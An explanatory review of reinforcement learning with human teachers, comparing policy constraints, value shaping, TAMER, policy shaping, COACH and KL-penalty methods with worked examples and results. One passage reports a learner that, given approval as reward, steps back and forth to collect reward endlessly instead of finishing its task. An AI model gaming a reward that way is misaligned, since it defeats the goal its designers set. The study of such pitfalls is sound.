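# Reinforcement learning with a human teacher: constraining the policy or shaping the value estimates

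## Background: a learner, a teacher and two places to use the teacher's feedback

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error, using a numerical reward to tell success from failure. It suits games, where a program can lose millions of times with little consequence. On a physical robot, every failed attempt takes time and wears the hardware, and on the road a failure can kill someone. Researchers therefore often add a human teacher, who shows the learner what to do, takes over the controls when it goes wrong, or marks its actions as good or bad. Most of the recent experiments with human teachers involve robot arms or simulated driving.

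A learner can use the teacher's feedback in two places. A policy constraint penalises the learner for choosing actions that differ from the teacher's. Value shaping uses the feedback to change the learner's estimates of how good each action is, which then determine what it does. The difference matters most when the teacher is competent but not the best possible. Taylor, Nissen and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning with Human Assistance*, want a teacher to speed up learning, but they don't want a mediocre teacher to harm the learner's final performance. These aims can conflict, because staying close to the teacher saves a great deal of blind exploration (in a simulated soccer task, three minutes of human guidance saved one of their algorithms seven hours of learning), but a learner that always stays close will not get much better than the teacher.

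### Rewards, policies and action values

At each step, the learner observes the state of its environment, picks an action, then receives a reward and a new state. For a robot, the state may be camera images and joint positions. The learner's policy, usually written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. Rewards are often sparse. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a robot gets 10 points for completing its task and loses 0.05 at every other step. The task reward is separate from the teacher's approval, since a teacher can dislike an action that leads to success.

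The learner tries to maximise the expected sum of its future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If γ were 0, only the next reward would count. Discounting favours quick success. In an example from the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1.0 is worth 0.86 to a learner that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17.

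The action value Q(s,a) is the expected total of these discounted rewards after taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. A learner with the action values of the best policy could act optimally by picking the action with the highest value in every state. In practice it has only estimates, which are poor early in training.

Temporal-difference learning improves the estimates one step of experience at a time. Richard Sutton, who published the first formal results on such methods in 1988, contrasted them with conventional learning from the gap between a prediction and the final outcome. A temporal-difference learner uses the gap between one prediction and the next, and so need not wait for the outcome. The update is

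Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α × (r + γ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a))

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy takes there, and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. The target is r + γ Q(s′,a′).

Suppose a robot is bringing a plug towards a socket and its estimate for moving left is 0.50. It moves left, receives no reward, and reaches a state where its estimate for the next action is 0.80. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, the target is 0 + 0.99 × 0.80 = 0.792. The error is 0.292, so the estimate for moving left rises to 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.292 = 0.529. It rises without a reward because the estimate in the next state is high. Suppose the next action then pushes the plug into the socket and earns a reward of 1. The episode is over, so the target is 1, and the estimate of 0.80 rises to 0.82. The next time the robot moves left, its target will be 0.99 × 0.82 = 0.812.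 A change to the estimate in one state therefore spreads to the states that lead to it, even if the change comes from a teacher.

A table can't hold a separate value for every combination of camera image and arm movement, so neural networks estimate the values instead. Many learners have two networks, a critic and an actor. The critic estimates Q(s,a), and training moves its output towards the temporal-difference target. The actor chooses the action, and training shifts its choices towards actions with higher estimates from the critic, so errors in those estimates lead to errors in behaviour.

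Each step produces a transition, which is a record of the state, action, reward and next state. The learner stores transitions in a replay buffer. *Finite-Time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning with Experience Replay* (2023) defines this buffer as a first-in, first-out queue, in which each new transition replaces the oldest. Each update uses a small random sample from the buffer. Some algorithms discard their data after every change to the policy, but off-policy algorithms keep old transitions across updates, as *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) explains. They can also learn from actions that their own policy did not choose, because the target requires only the reward and next state that followed an action. A person's actions can therefore be stored in the buffer with the learner's own.

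### What a teacher can supply

*Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics* (Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2022) divides teachers' feedback into evaluations of what the learner did and instructions about what to do. Either kind can be absolute ("that was bad", "steer to this angle") or relative ("this attempt was better than that one", "a little further left"). Relative feedback takes less mental effort to give but carries less information.

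A demonstration is a recording of the teacher doing the task, state by state and action by action. Behaviour cloning fits a policy to this recording by supervised learning. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, describe a drone that learned to fly along a forest trail from a hiker's camera images and walking directions. The recording shows what the teacher did in each state the teacher visited, but not how much worse the alternatives were or what to do in other states. Because it lacks data on those other states, a cloned policy that makes small errors drifts into states the teacher never entered and makes larger errors there. This mismatch between the states in training and the states in use is called covariate shift.

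In an intervention, the teacher watches the learner work, takes control when something goes wrong, and later hands control back. The teacher's actions during the takeover are short demonstrations in the states the learner has strayed into. The takeover also indicates that something was wrong with what the learner was doing just before, but not which earlier action caused the trouble, so designers have to guess. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReF-HIL*, penalize up to ten of the robot's own actions before each takeover. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), who trained simulated drivers with human supervisors in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, also treat the absence of intervention as a sign that the learner is acting as the teacher would like. That is a generous assumption, since a supervisor may be slow, tired, or willing to let a small fault pass.

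The teacher need not always be a person. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a second program learns alongside the robot's policy and decides when to intervene, which correction to make and when to return control. A human can still take over if safety requires it.

Judgements require the least skill from the teacher, who presses a button for good or bad, or picks the better of two attempts. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, point out that such a teacher need not be able to perform the task, only to judge it accurately. However, "bad" does not tell the learner what would have been better, so the learner has to find that out by trying. Mistakes are also harder to correct. According to Celemin and colleagues, one mistaken punishment can take many further signals to reverse, while correct demonstrations can outnumber a wrong one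 fairly easily. A preference between two whole attempts is even less specific, because it does not show which step made one attempt better.

### Penalising the choice or changing the values

A single decision with two actions can show how policy constraints and value shaping differ. Action A gives a reward of 0.6 and action B gives 1.0. The episode ends after either action, so these rewards are also the true action values. The teacher picks A 90% of the time, perhaps out of habit, and B 10% of the time, and so earns 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.64 on average. That is worse than the 0.80 average from tossing a coin, but a teacher with one such bad habit may still choose well in every other state. A learner that copies the teacher perfectly also averages 0.64, while one that knows the action values and is free to act on them earns 1.0.

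With a policy constraint, the actor looks for the policy that gives the largest value of

average of Q(s,a) under π − λ × D(π, β)

where β is the teacher's policy, D is a measure of the distance between the two policies in state s, and λ is the price of that distance. Nobody can ask a person for an action in every state a robot passes through, so β is usually a reference policy, a model fitted to the teacher's recorded actions. A common choice for D is the KL divergence, which adds up π(a) × ln(π(a)/β(a)) over all actions. It is zero for a learner that copies the teacher's probabilities exactly. In the two-action example it is about 0.1 for a learner that always picks A and about 2.3 for one that always picks B.

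The constraint can also be a hard limit. Zhao and colleagues first require the policy to stay within a set distance of a policy fitted to human interventions, then convert this limit into a penalty whose weight grows in states where the robot exceeds it. For continuous movements, the distance can be a squared difference, and it need not be measured from the teacher. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) penalizes the actor for the squared distance between its action and the one proposed by a large pre-trained robot model, and separately limits how far the action may be from a prediction of the human correction.

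With value shaping, the penalty disappears and the actor maximises

average of Q_T(s,a) under π

where Q_T is a critic that the teacher's feedback has altered. The alteration may be a negative reward at each takeover, a rule that the teacher's action must rank above the one it replaced, or a direct label on particular values. Peng and colleagues use labels. Training pulls the value of the teacher's action towards +1 and the value of the replaced action towards −1, and temporal-difference updates then carry these numbers to other states.

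If the learner picks B and the teacher overrides it with A, a policy constraint leaves the estimate for B at 1.0 but penalizes choosing B. Value shaping instead labels A +1 and B −1, which lowers the estimate for B, so an actor that follows the values will move to A without any penalty for disagreeing with the teacher. Value shaping therefore does not by its nature protect a learner from its teacher's errors. If the task reward also trains the critic, observed payoffs of 1.0 can push the estimate for B back up. The method of Peng and colleagues uses no task reward, and they acknowledge that its values are not grounded in estimates of true returns.

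Luo and colleagues argue in *ReF-HIL* against relying on a policy constraint, because it keeps penalizing deviations after the learner has found something better. They also criticize value shaping, because accepting or rejecting individual actions does not show the learner which behaviour completes the task. Zhao and colleagues defend the constraint on the grounds that early value estimates are unreliable and that imitation is the better guide wherever people act consistently.

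The learner can also use the teacher's data without a penalty or an altered value, by adding the teacher's transitions to its replay buffer and applying its ordinary update to them. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2023) introduced a widely used algorithm for this, RLPD, which keeps earlier data in a separate buffer and draws half of each training batch from that buffer and half from the learner's new experience. *SERL* (2024), a software package for training robots, builds on RLPD and can use demonstrations as the earlier data, so a few human recordings may still supply half of every batch after hours of robot practice.

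Such data affects which values the critic learns soonest more than it affects the values themselves. In the two-action example, the teacher's records would contain nine A's with a payoff of 0.6 for every B with a payoff of 1.0. A critic trained on them would still learn the right value for each action, but with less evidence about B. Luo and colleagues object that replay alone does not explicitly use the judgement behind an intervention, which is that the robot should change what it is doing.

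Many systems combine these approaches. *Res-HIL* (2026) uses the timing of interventions to shape the reward, and it uses the teacher's actions as direct training targets for the policy. Experimenters cannot tell from a good overall score which part produced it, so they have to remove one part and run the training again.

### Two baselines and two measures

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) is one of two older systems that recur as points of comparison. It lets the teacher decide when to take over, then retrains the policy to imitate the teacher's actions during these recoveries, along with an initial set of demonstrations. It has no reward and no critic, so it cannot determine whether some other action would have been better.

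Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, collect corrections in much the same way but use them to train an ordinary off-policy actor-critic learner that maximises task reward. Their system, HIL-SERL, stores each correction in two replay buffers, one for demonstrations and one for the robot's own experience. It neither penalises the policy for departing from the teacher nor assigns a lower value to the action that the teacher replaced.

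Experiments with interventions usually report an autonomous success rate, the share of attempts that the learner completes without human help, and an intervention rate, the share of training steps that the teacher controlled. In the *ReF-HIL* experiments, Luo and colleagues compute the intervention rate for each episode and then average across episodes. A falling intervention rate may mean that the learner has improved or only that the teacher has become more tolerant, so the autonomous success rate is a more reliable measure of what the learner can do, if the experimenters measure it in separate trials after training.

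## The first comparisons: human feedback as reward, as value or as advice on actions

Researchers compared ways of using a teacher's feedback long before systems such as HIL-SERL. The experiments in this section date from 2009 to 2017 and mostly used small games and simulated control problems, with teachers who marked actions as good or bad instead of taking the controls. The learners are out of date, but their designers had to decide whether to treat a person's approval as a reward, as an estimate of value, or as advice about what to do, and that question is still open.

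### TAMER: a model of the trainer's approval

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, a learner that uses no task reward. A person watches it act and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. With these key presses as labels, TAMER uses supervised learning to fit a function H(s,a) that predicts how much approval action a will get in state s. It then takes the action with the highest prediction. TAMER does not add up future approval the way a reinforcement learner adds up future reward. Knox and Stone reasoned that a trainer who punishes a move has already considered where it leads, which makes a key press more like an action value than a reward.

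A trainer presses a key some time after the action being judged. In mountain car, a simulated task in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain the speed to climb one, TAMER chose an action about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge each one. It therefore spread the credit for each press over the actions taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier. When the trainer pressed nothing, TAMER made no update, since the trainer might be satisfied or no longer paying attention.

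Nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris, and by the third game it cleared about 66 lines per game. The strongest rival programs eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but learned nothing in their first 500 games. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the play further. On mountain car, with 19 trainers, TAMER outperformed a well-tuned reinforcement learner for five episodes, after which the two performed about equally.

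### Four ways to add approval to a task reward

Knox and Stone wanted to keep TAMER's fast start without its low ceiling. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, took finished models of H and tried eight ways of adding them to SARSA(λ), a temporal-difference learner that also passes each error back to earlier steps. ("MDP reward" is the task reward.) They later concentrated on four of the eight. With w as the weight on the trainer's approval, these are:

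- **Reward shaping** adds predicted approval to the task reward: r′ = r + w × H(s,a).
- **Q augmentation** adds it to the action value wherever the learner uses that value: Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) + w × H(s,a).
- **Action biasing** uses the same sum, but only to choose an action. The updates use Q alone.
- **Control sharing** takes the action with the highest H with probability w (at most 1), and otherwise lets the learner choose as usual.

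Except in Q augmentation, w shrank by 2% after every episode, so the trainer's influence faded. Reward shaping and Q augmentation are forms of value shaping. Like a policy constraint, action biasing and control sharing move the learner's behaviour towards the trainer's preferences without changing its value updates.

The earlier choice between A, which gives a reward of 0.6, and B, which gives 1.0, shows the difference. Suppose the trainer approves of A (H = 1) and disapproves of B (H = −1), and w starts at 0.5. Under action biasing, a learner that has tried both actions compares 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 with 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 and picks A. Its stored estimates are still 0.6 and 1.0, so it switches to B once w falls below 0.2, which takes 46 episodes. Under reward shaping, the stored estimates become 1.1 and 0.5. As w fades, further tries of A lower its estimate to 0.6, but the estimate for B stays at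 0.5 until the learner happens to try B again.

In the 2010 experiment, Knox and Stone used one model of H from a typical trainer and another from the best of 19. They ran each method on mountain car for 500 episodes, at least 30 times. Action biasing earned the most reward over the whole run with both models, and control sharing came second. By the end, both methods also outperformed the trainers' models they started from. The least influential method added a bonus that, under certain conditions, provably leaves the best policy unchanged. It used H only to rate states, but Knox and Stone suspected that approval mostly indicates which action is better within a state.

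Most methods did better when the learner's starting estimates were low. When they were too high, each attempt at an action lowered its estimate, so the actions the trainer favoured, which the learner tried most, soon looked worse than those it had rarely tried. With high starting estimates, reward shaping was the only method that consistently improved final performance.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) repeated the mountain car test of the four methods and added a second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart. On both tasks, action biasing and control sharing beat SARSA(λ) alone and the trainer's model alone, both over the whole run and at its end. Q augmentation also did so on the pole task, but by smaller margins. Reward shaping helped on mountain car but made no significant difference on the pole task, even at the best weight tried.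 Knox and Stone concluded that "the more a technique directly affects action selection, the better it does", and that the more it alters the value updates, the worse it does. For the pole task, they used only one model of H, which one of them had trained.

In all these tests, human training ended before reinforcement learning began. Knox and Stone (2011), in *Augmenting Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, let a trainer step in at any time, and raised w in states similar to those with recent feedback. Action biasing and control sharing again did better than SARSA(λ), but with only three runs per condition the differences could not reach statistical significance. Each run needed a person for roughly 8 to 15 minutes, whereas a recorded model of H could be reused for any number of runs.

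### Policy shaping: labels as evidence about actions

Adding approval to a reward or a value requires a decision about how many points a "good" is worth. In 2013, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, avoided that decision by treating each label as evidence about which action is right. Their algorithm, Advise, needs an estimate of C, the probability that a label is correct. If an action has received D more positive labels than negative ones in some state, the probability that it is right is

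C^D / (C^D + (1 − C)^D)

Here D is a count, not the distance in the policy constraint. The formula is Bayes' rule starting from even odds. Each positive label multiplies the odds that the action is right by C/(1 − C), and each negative label divides them by the same factor. With C = 0.8 the factor is 4, so a surplus of two positive labels gives odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94. With C = 0.55 the same surplus gives only 0.60, and reaching 0.94 takes a surplus of 14. With C = 0.5 the labels are random and don't change the odds. Griffith and colleagues also assumed that only one action in each state is right, so praise for one action counts against the others.

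The learner's own experience supplies a second set of probabilities. Griffith and colleagues used Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a distribution of plausible values for each action, to estimate the probability that each action is best. Advise multiplies the two probabilities for each action and rescales the products to add up to 1. Suppose experience gives A a probability of 0.3 and B 0.7, while two positive labels for A give 0.94 and 0.06. The products are about 0.28 and 0.04, so the learner picks A 87% of the time. If more practice raises B to 0.99 and the teacher adds no labels, the learner picks B 86% of the time. The teacher's influence fades as the learner gains confidence, so the designer does not have to schedule the reduction.

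Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on a 5×5 version of Pac-Man with one ghost and a 4×4 version of Frogger with two cars. The teacher was a program that held the correct action for every state, and the experimenters set how often it gave feedback and how often that feedback was right. The table gives the gain in total reward over 300 games, as a share of the maximum possible, with Pac-Man first and Frogger second. Zero means the agent did no better than one learning without a teacher.

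| Method | Every action labelled, all labels right | 10% labelled, all right | Every action labelled, 55% right | 50% labelled, 80% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | 0.77 / 0.45 | 0.21 / 0.16 | −0.01 / 0.02 | 0.13 / 0.22 |
| Action biasing | 0.58 / 0.16 | 0.16 / 0.04 | −0.33 / 0.05 | 0.25 / 0.09 |
| Reward shaping | 0.54 / 0.11 | 0.14 / 0.03 | −0.47 / 0.00 | 0.17 / 0.05 |
| Control sharing | 0.34 / 0.07 | 0.01 / 0.02 | −2.87 / −0.32 | −0.18 / 0.01 |

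Advise had the largest gains when all the labels were correct and did almost no harm when they were nearly random. It was robust partly because it alone received the true value of C, while Griffith and colleagues tuned the other methods on perfect labels and kept those settings throughout. When they varied the points that action biasing gave to each label, the best setting for the nearly random labels was zero.

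Griffith and colleagues also gave Advise wrong estimates of C. When the true value was 0.8, an estimate of 0.55 made Advise learn about as slowly as it did with no teacher. An estimate of 1.0 sped up learning in these games, though they warn that overestimates can lead to a worse policy. In a larger Frogger with 33,360 states, Advise still helped, while the other three methods made almost no difference. They had deliberately kept the settings tuned for the small game, which made the teacher's influence too weak and caused it to fade too quickly for the larger one.

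Reviewers for NeurIPS, the conference that accepted the paper, raised several objections in their published reviews. Two called the tasks too easy or toy problems. One argued that counting labels converts them to values after all. Griffith and colleagues replied that the count never enters the learner's estimates of future reward. Another reviewer worried about teachers who deliberately change what they reward. For example, someone teaching a rat to pull a chain first rewards it for approaching the chain, then only for touching it, and finally only for pulling it. Griffith and colleagues replied that early praise would guide exploration and the learner's own value estimates would take over once the praise stopped.

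### People in place of the simulated teacher

*Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) tested the method with 26 people. Each person watched the same recorded Pac-Man games and marked moves as correct or bad. A learner then played 1,000 games with those labels fixed from the start and C set to 0.7. On one board it averaged 426 points without a teacher, 444 with a simulated teacher and 462 with the people's labels. On another board the averages were 354, 372 and 413.

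The simulated teacher lost because it knew only one winning strategy and marked moves from others as bad, whereas people may have accepted several. In 2016, Sahni, Harrison and colleagues tested that explanation in *Policy Shaping in Domains with Multiple Optimal Policies* and found that accepting more strategies does not always speed up learning. In a grid with pits, the learner reached its best performance at about episode 177 when a simulated teacher approved every best route. It did so at about episode 109 when the teacher approved only the risky route beside the pits, because there was less to explore. In a larger grid with wide corridors and many best routes, learning was slowest with a teacher that labelled only one path.

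People gave no label about 30% of the time. Cederborg and colleagues found that counting silence as approval improved learning, even when they had told people that the learner would take silence as criticism. However, the moves in the recorded games were better than random, so approving all of them would also have helped.

Cederborg and colleagues did not test reward shaping on the same labels, so their result supports policy shaping with real people but does not show that it works better than converting the labels into reward. They did show that policy shaping is close to a policy constraint. Their learner picked actions with probabilities proportional to e^(Q/τ), where τ sets how random its choices are. Multiplying these probabilities by the teacher's and rescaling gives exactly the policy that maximises average Q minus τ times the KL divergence from the teacher's rescaled probabilities.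 This is the policy constraint with τ as the penalty weight λ.

### COACH: feedback that depends on what the learner already does

TAMER and Advise both rely on the teacher judging an action the same way however well the learner is doing. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this by asking online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal without crossing a forbidden area. In the first two episodes, some dogs walked through the forbidden area, some took a safe but slow detour, and some took the best route. In the third, every dog took the detour. On a scale from −50 to 50, people gave the first step of the detour an average of +9.8 if the dog had previously walked through the forbidden area, −18.3 if it had always taken the detour, and −10.8 if it had previously taken the best route.

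MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that such feedback resembles an advantage, which is the value of an action minus the average value of what the learner now does:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Suppose the forbidden route is worth 0, the detour 0.5 and the best route 1. The detour then has an advantage of +0.5 for a dog that always takes the forbidden route and −0.5 for one that always takes the best route. Praise for a good action should also fade as the learner adopts it, because the action's advantage falls to zero. The dog experiment supports the change of sign, but people gave −18.3 to a dog that always took the detour, which should have received about zero under this model.

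Their algorithm, COACH, puts the feedback f where an actor-critic learner would put its critic's estimate of the advantage:

change in policy parameters = α × f × ∇π(s,a) / π(s,a)

The gradient ∇π(s,a) is the direction in parameter space that makes the action more likely. Praise moves the policy's parameters in that direction, and criticism moves them in the opposite direction. COACH trains the policy directly from this feedback, without a critic or a task reward.

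In a simulated grid, MacGlashan and colleagues tested three learners with three kinds of feedback. Q-learning, which maximises future reward, did best when the feedback was an ordinary task reward. TAMER did slightly better than COACH when the feedback marked each action as right or wrong. When the feedback was an advantage, COACH did best, and 29% of TAMER runs never improved in 100 episodes. Each learner did best with the feedback it was built for, so the ranking depends on how people give feedback.

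They also trained a wheeled robot with a camera, which chose an action every 33 milliseconds. COACH learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, and TAMER learned three of them. The trainer was one of the researchers and knew how to use COACH's strengths. Praise could make TAMER unlearn an action. After many rewards in quick succession had driven its prediction for staying still very high, a single reward counted as a low label, which pulled the prediction down and made the robot move. In 2021 Shah, Halpern and colleagues found that COACH can behave suboptimally under all three kinds of feedback, and proved that a modified version converges (*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*).

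### Why advice on actions often did better

The simplest explanation is that people's approval already takes the future into account, and a reinforcement learner that treats it as reward counts the future again. In the grid experiment, an extreme case, Q-learning received +1 for each correct step and +5 for reaching the goal. The best route took nine steps and earned at most 13 points. But a learner that kept stepping forward and back could collect +1 on every second step forever, which is worth about 50 at a discount factor of 0.99, so Q-learning tried to avoid finishing. Griffith and colleagues found similar loops with reward shaping in Frogger, and had to make the feedback reward a hundredth of what they used in Pac-Man.

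Advice on actions also works sooner, because it changes the learner's next choice, while a shaped reward changes behaviour only after the learner has updated its values. Action biasing and Advise do not alter the value updates, so the learner can keep collecting accurate evidence about the task while it follows the teacher. This benefit requires a task reward, which TAMER and COACH did not have in these experiments, so they had no independent check on a teacher's mistakes.

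The small games avoided several difficulties. Advise counts labels separately for each state and action, but a robot's camera almost never produces the same image twice, so nearly every count would be zero. *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, by Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, later replaced the counts with a neural network and matched or beat its baselines on average, again in simulation. Advise's simulated teachers also labelled each action immediately, so it avoided the problem of delayed feedback that TAMER and COACH had to handle.

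The simulated teachers' mistakes also did unusually little harm. Griffith and colleagues flipped some of the correct labels at random, so repeated labels tended to correct earlier errors. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge that a person who misjudges an action once may well misjudge it again. If a teacher with C = 0.8 wrongly praises the same action ten times, Advise calculates odds of more than a million to one that the action is right.

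## Keeping the policy close to the teacher

In Pac-Man, Cederborg and colleagues multiplied the learner's action probabilities by the teacher's. For any teacher whose action probabilities are known, this multiplication solves the problem of constraining the learner's policy with a KL penalty. The solution shows how far a penalty of a given size holds the learner back, and why later designers made the penalty fade during training or vary from state to state.

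### The best policy under a KL penalty

In a single state, the learner looks for the probabilities π(a) that maximise

sum of π(a) × Q(a) − α × sum of π(a) × ln(π(a)/β(a))

Both sums run over all actions, β(a) is the teacher's probability for action a, and α is now the penalty weight instead of the learning rate. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the learner can raise one only by lowering another. Moving a little probability from one action to another changes the total in proportion to the difference between the two actions in

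Q(a) − α × ln(π(a)/β(a))

At the best policy no such move helps, so this quantity is the same for every action. Solving for π(a) gives

π(a) = β(a) × exp(Q(a)/α) / Z

where Z is the sum of β(a) × exp(Q(a)/α) over all actions. The learner starts from the teacher's probabilities, multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's value, and divides by Z so that the results add up to 1.

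In the earlier example, the teacher picks A (worth 0.6) 90% of the time and B (worth 1.0) 10% of the time. With α = 1, the products are 0.9 × e^0.6 = 1.64 for A and 0.1 × e^1 = 0.27 for B. The learner picks B 14% of the time and earns 0.66 on average, barely more than the teacher's 0.64. With α = 0.1, the exponents become 6 and 10, so the learner picks B 86% of the time and earns 0.94. The two actions are equally likely when α is about 0.18. If every reward were ten times as large, α would have to be ten times as large to give the same policy.

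The learner's choices depend on the teacher's habits as well as the values. If the teacher picked B only 1% of the time, a learner with α = 0.1 would pick it 36% of the time. If the teacher never picked B, the learner would never pick it either, however valuable it was. This penalty lets a learner choose better among the actions its teacher sometimes takes, but it can't add actions the teacher never takes. A Gaussian (bell-curve) model of a person's movements gives every movement some probability, but a movement far from the person's average needs a very large advantage in value to become likely.

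If the values are correct, the best policy under the penalty never gets less average reward than the teacher. A policy that copies the teacher exactly has no penalty, so its score, the average reward minus the penalty, equals the teacher's average reward. The best policy must score at least as high, so its average reward exceeds the teacher's by at least α times the divergence between them. The same argument works for a task with many steps if the penalties are summed over the steps, because copying the teacher still adds no penalty.

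The guarantee no longer holds when the values are incorrect, and a small α becomes dangerous. Suppose there is a third action, C, which the teacher takes once in a thousand times by accident. C is worth 0, but the critic estimates its value at 2.0. With α = 1, the learner picks C about 0.4% of the time. With α = 0.1, it picks C more than 99% of the time. The same small α that let the learner move from A to B also lets it follow the critic's worst mistake. A large α is safer early in training, when the critic makes many such mistakes, but later it only limits how much the learner can improve on the teacher.

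### The two directions of KL divergence

KL divergence is not symmetric. The penalty above, from learner to teacher, averages ln(π(a)/β(a)) over the learner's actions and becomes infinite if the learner takes an action the teacher never takes. The opposite divergence, from teacher to learner, averages ln(β(a)/π(a)) over the teacher's actions. It becomes infinite if the learner never takes an action that the teacher sometimes takes, but it does not directly penalize new actions. Machine-learning papers usually call the first direction "reverse" and the second "forward".

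The table shows how often the learner picks B at the best policy under each penalty.

| Penalty weight | Teacher picks B 10% of the time: learner-to-teacher | Teacher picks B 10% of the time: teacher-to-learner | Teacher never picks B: learner-to-teacher | Teacher never picks B: teacher-to-learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 86% | 78% | 0% | 75% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 98% | 0% | 98% |

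With a weight of 0.1, the teacher-to-learner penalty makes the learner keep picking the inferior action A 22% of the time, but it lets the learner adopt an action the teacher never tried.

*Teacher-Guided Tool Learning for Small Language Models via Bidirectional KL Constraints* (Gao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) analyses an objective with both penalties. The paper proves that the best policy under this objective gets at least as much reward as the teacher, and it bounds how far each action's probability can move from the teacher's. If the rewards span a range Δ and the teacher-to-learner penalty has weight b, every action keeps at least b/(b + Δ) of its probability under the teacher. If the learner-to-teacher penalty has weight a, no action gets more than exp(Δ/a) times its probability under the teacher. In the two-action example, Δ is 0.4 and the teacher gives A a probability of 90%, so b =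 0.1 keeps A at 18% or more, and a = 1 keeps B at about 15% or less. The proof assumes that the learner finds the exact optimum and that the teacher gives every action some probability.

The choice of direction also depends on what the teacher can supply. Behaviour cloning on recorded actions minimises the teacher-to-learner divergence, so adding a cloning loss to a reinforcement learner constrains the policy in that direction and requires only recordings. The learner-to-teacher direction requires the teacher's probability for each action the learner takes, which another program or a reference policy can supply but a person can't.

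### Penalties that fade

Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018), in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much leaving the penalty on harmed the learner's performance. Their teacher was a small neural network already trained on DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in three-dimensional worlds, including mazes and games of laser tag. The learner was a larger network that gathered its own experience. For each state the learner visited, the teacher supplied its action probabilities. The learner minimised its usual reinforcement-learning loss plus a weighted teacher-to-learner penalty.

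The scores below are averages over the 30 tasks, with each task's score capped at 100, which is human performance. The teacher scored 39.7 at the end of its training.

| Penalty weight | Score after 1 billion frames | Score after 10 billion frames |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 31.1 | 51.9 |
| Constant at 1 | 40.0 | 41.2 |
| Constant at 2 | 39.6 | 40.8 |
| From 1 to 0 over 2 billion frames | 40.1 | 60.8 |
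| From 1 to 0 over 4 billion frames | 39.9 | 53.1 |
| From 2 to 0 over 4 billion frames | 39.2 | 50.3 |
| Adjusted automatically | 39.4 | 56.9 |

After a billion frames, every learner with a teacher was well ahead of the one without. But the learners with a constant penalty finished just above the teacher and about ten points below the learner without a teacher. Fading the penalty helped only if it was fast enough. With the slowest schedule from a starting weight of 2, the learner also finished slightly below the one without a teacher.

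Schmitt and colleagues could find a good schedule by trying several, but that takes a lot of computation. Their automatic alternative was to train a population of learners in parallel. From time to time, each learner copied the network and settings of a better one, then changed the settings slightly. The penalty weight fell to almost zero after about two billion frames, without a preset schedule. The procedure could also discard a bad teacher. In a version with one specialist teacher per task, the specialist for laser tag against one opponent had learned nothing, and its weight soon fell to zero. The learner still mastered that game by using what it had learned from the specialist for laser tag against three opponents.

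A constant penalty does not always do so much damage. Spigler (2024), in *Proximal Policy Distillation*, added one to PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy from its own previous version, not from a teacher. On 11 Atari games, learners with larger networks than their teachers reached 1.10 times the teachers' scores. Spigler then damaged some teachers by adding random noise to their networks, which cut their scores on four Atari games to 34% of the original. Learners trained only to match the damaged teachers, in states the learners themselves visited, reached 46%, and those that also used the task reward reached 64%. On four games from Procgen, which generates new levels for testing, the damaged teachers scored 65%, the learners that only matched them 64%, and the learners with a reward 71%. Using the reward corrected part of the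 damage, but learners still penalized for departing from a bad teacher did not recover fully. Smaller penalty weights slowed learning somewhat and left more room to surpass the teacher.

In *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026) used a fading penalty to train OpenVLA in simulation. OpenVLA is a large model that takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. The reference policy was a copy of the model fitted to 2,000 expert demonstrations. The researchers held the weight of the teacher-to-learner penalty at 0.6 for 100,000 steps, then reduced it to zero over the next 200,000. After a million steps, the learner succeeded in 93% of attempts in familiar scenes and 77% in unfamiliar ones. Plain PPO reached 75% and 64% after a million steps, and 92% and 77% after two million. The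 reference policy succeeded in 82% and 62%.

Keeping the weight at 0.6 throughout gave 86% and 75%, a much smaller drop than in the Kickstarting experiment. Starting PPO from the reference policy with no penalty gave 87% and 69%, so the penalty helped more than a good starting point. But a penalty that started at 0.1 gave only 68% and 52%, worse than no teacher at all, which suggests that weak guidance can hurt. With only one or two training runs per setting, some of these differences may be due to chance.

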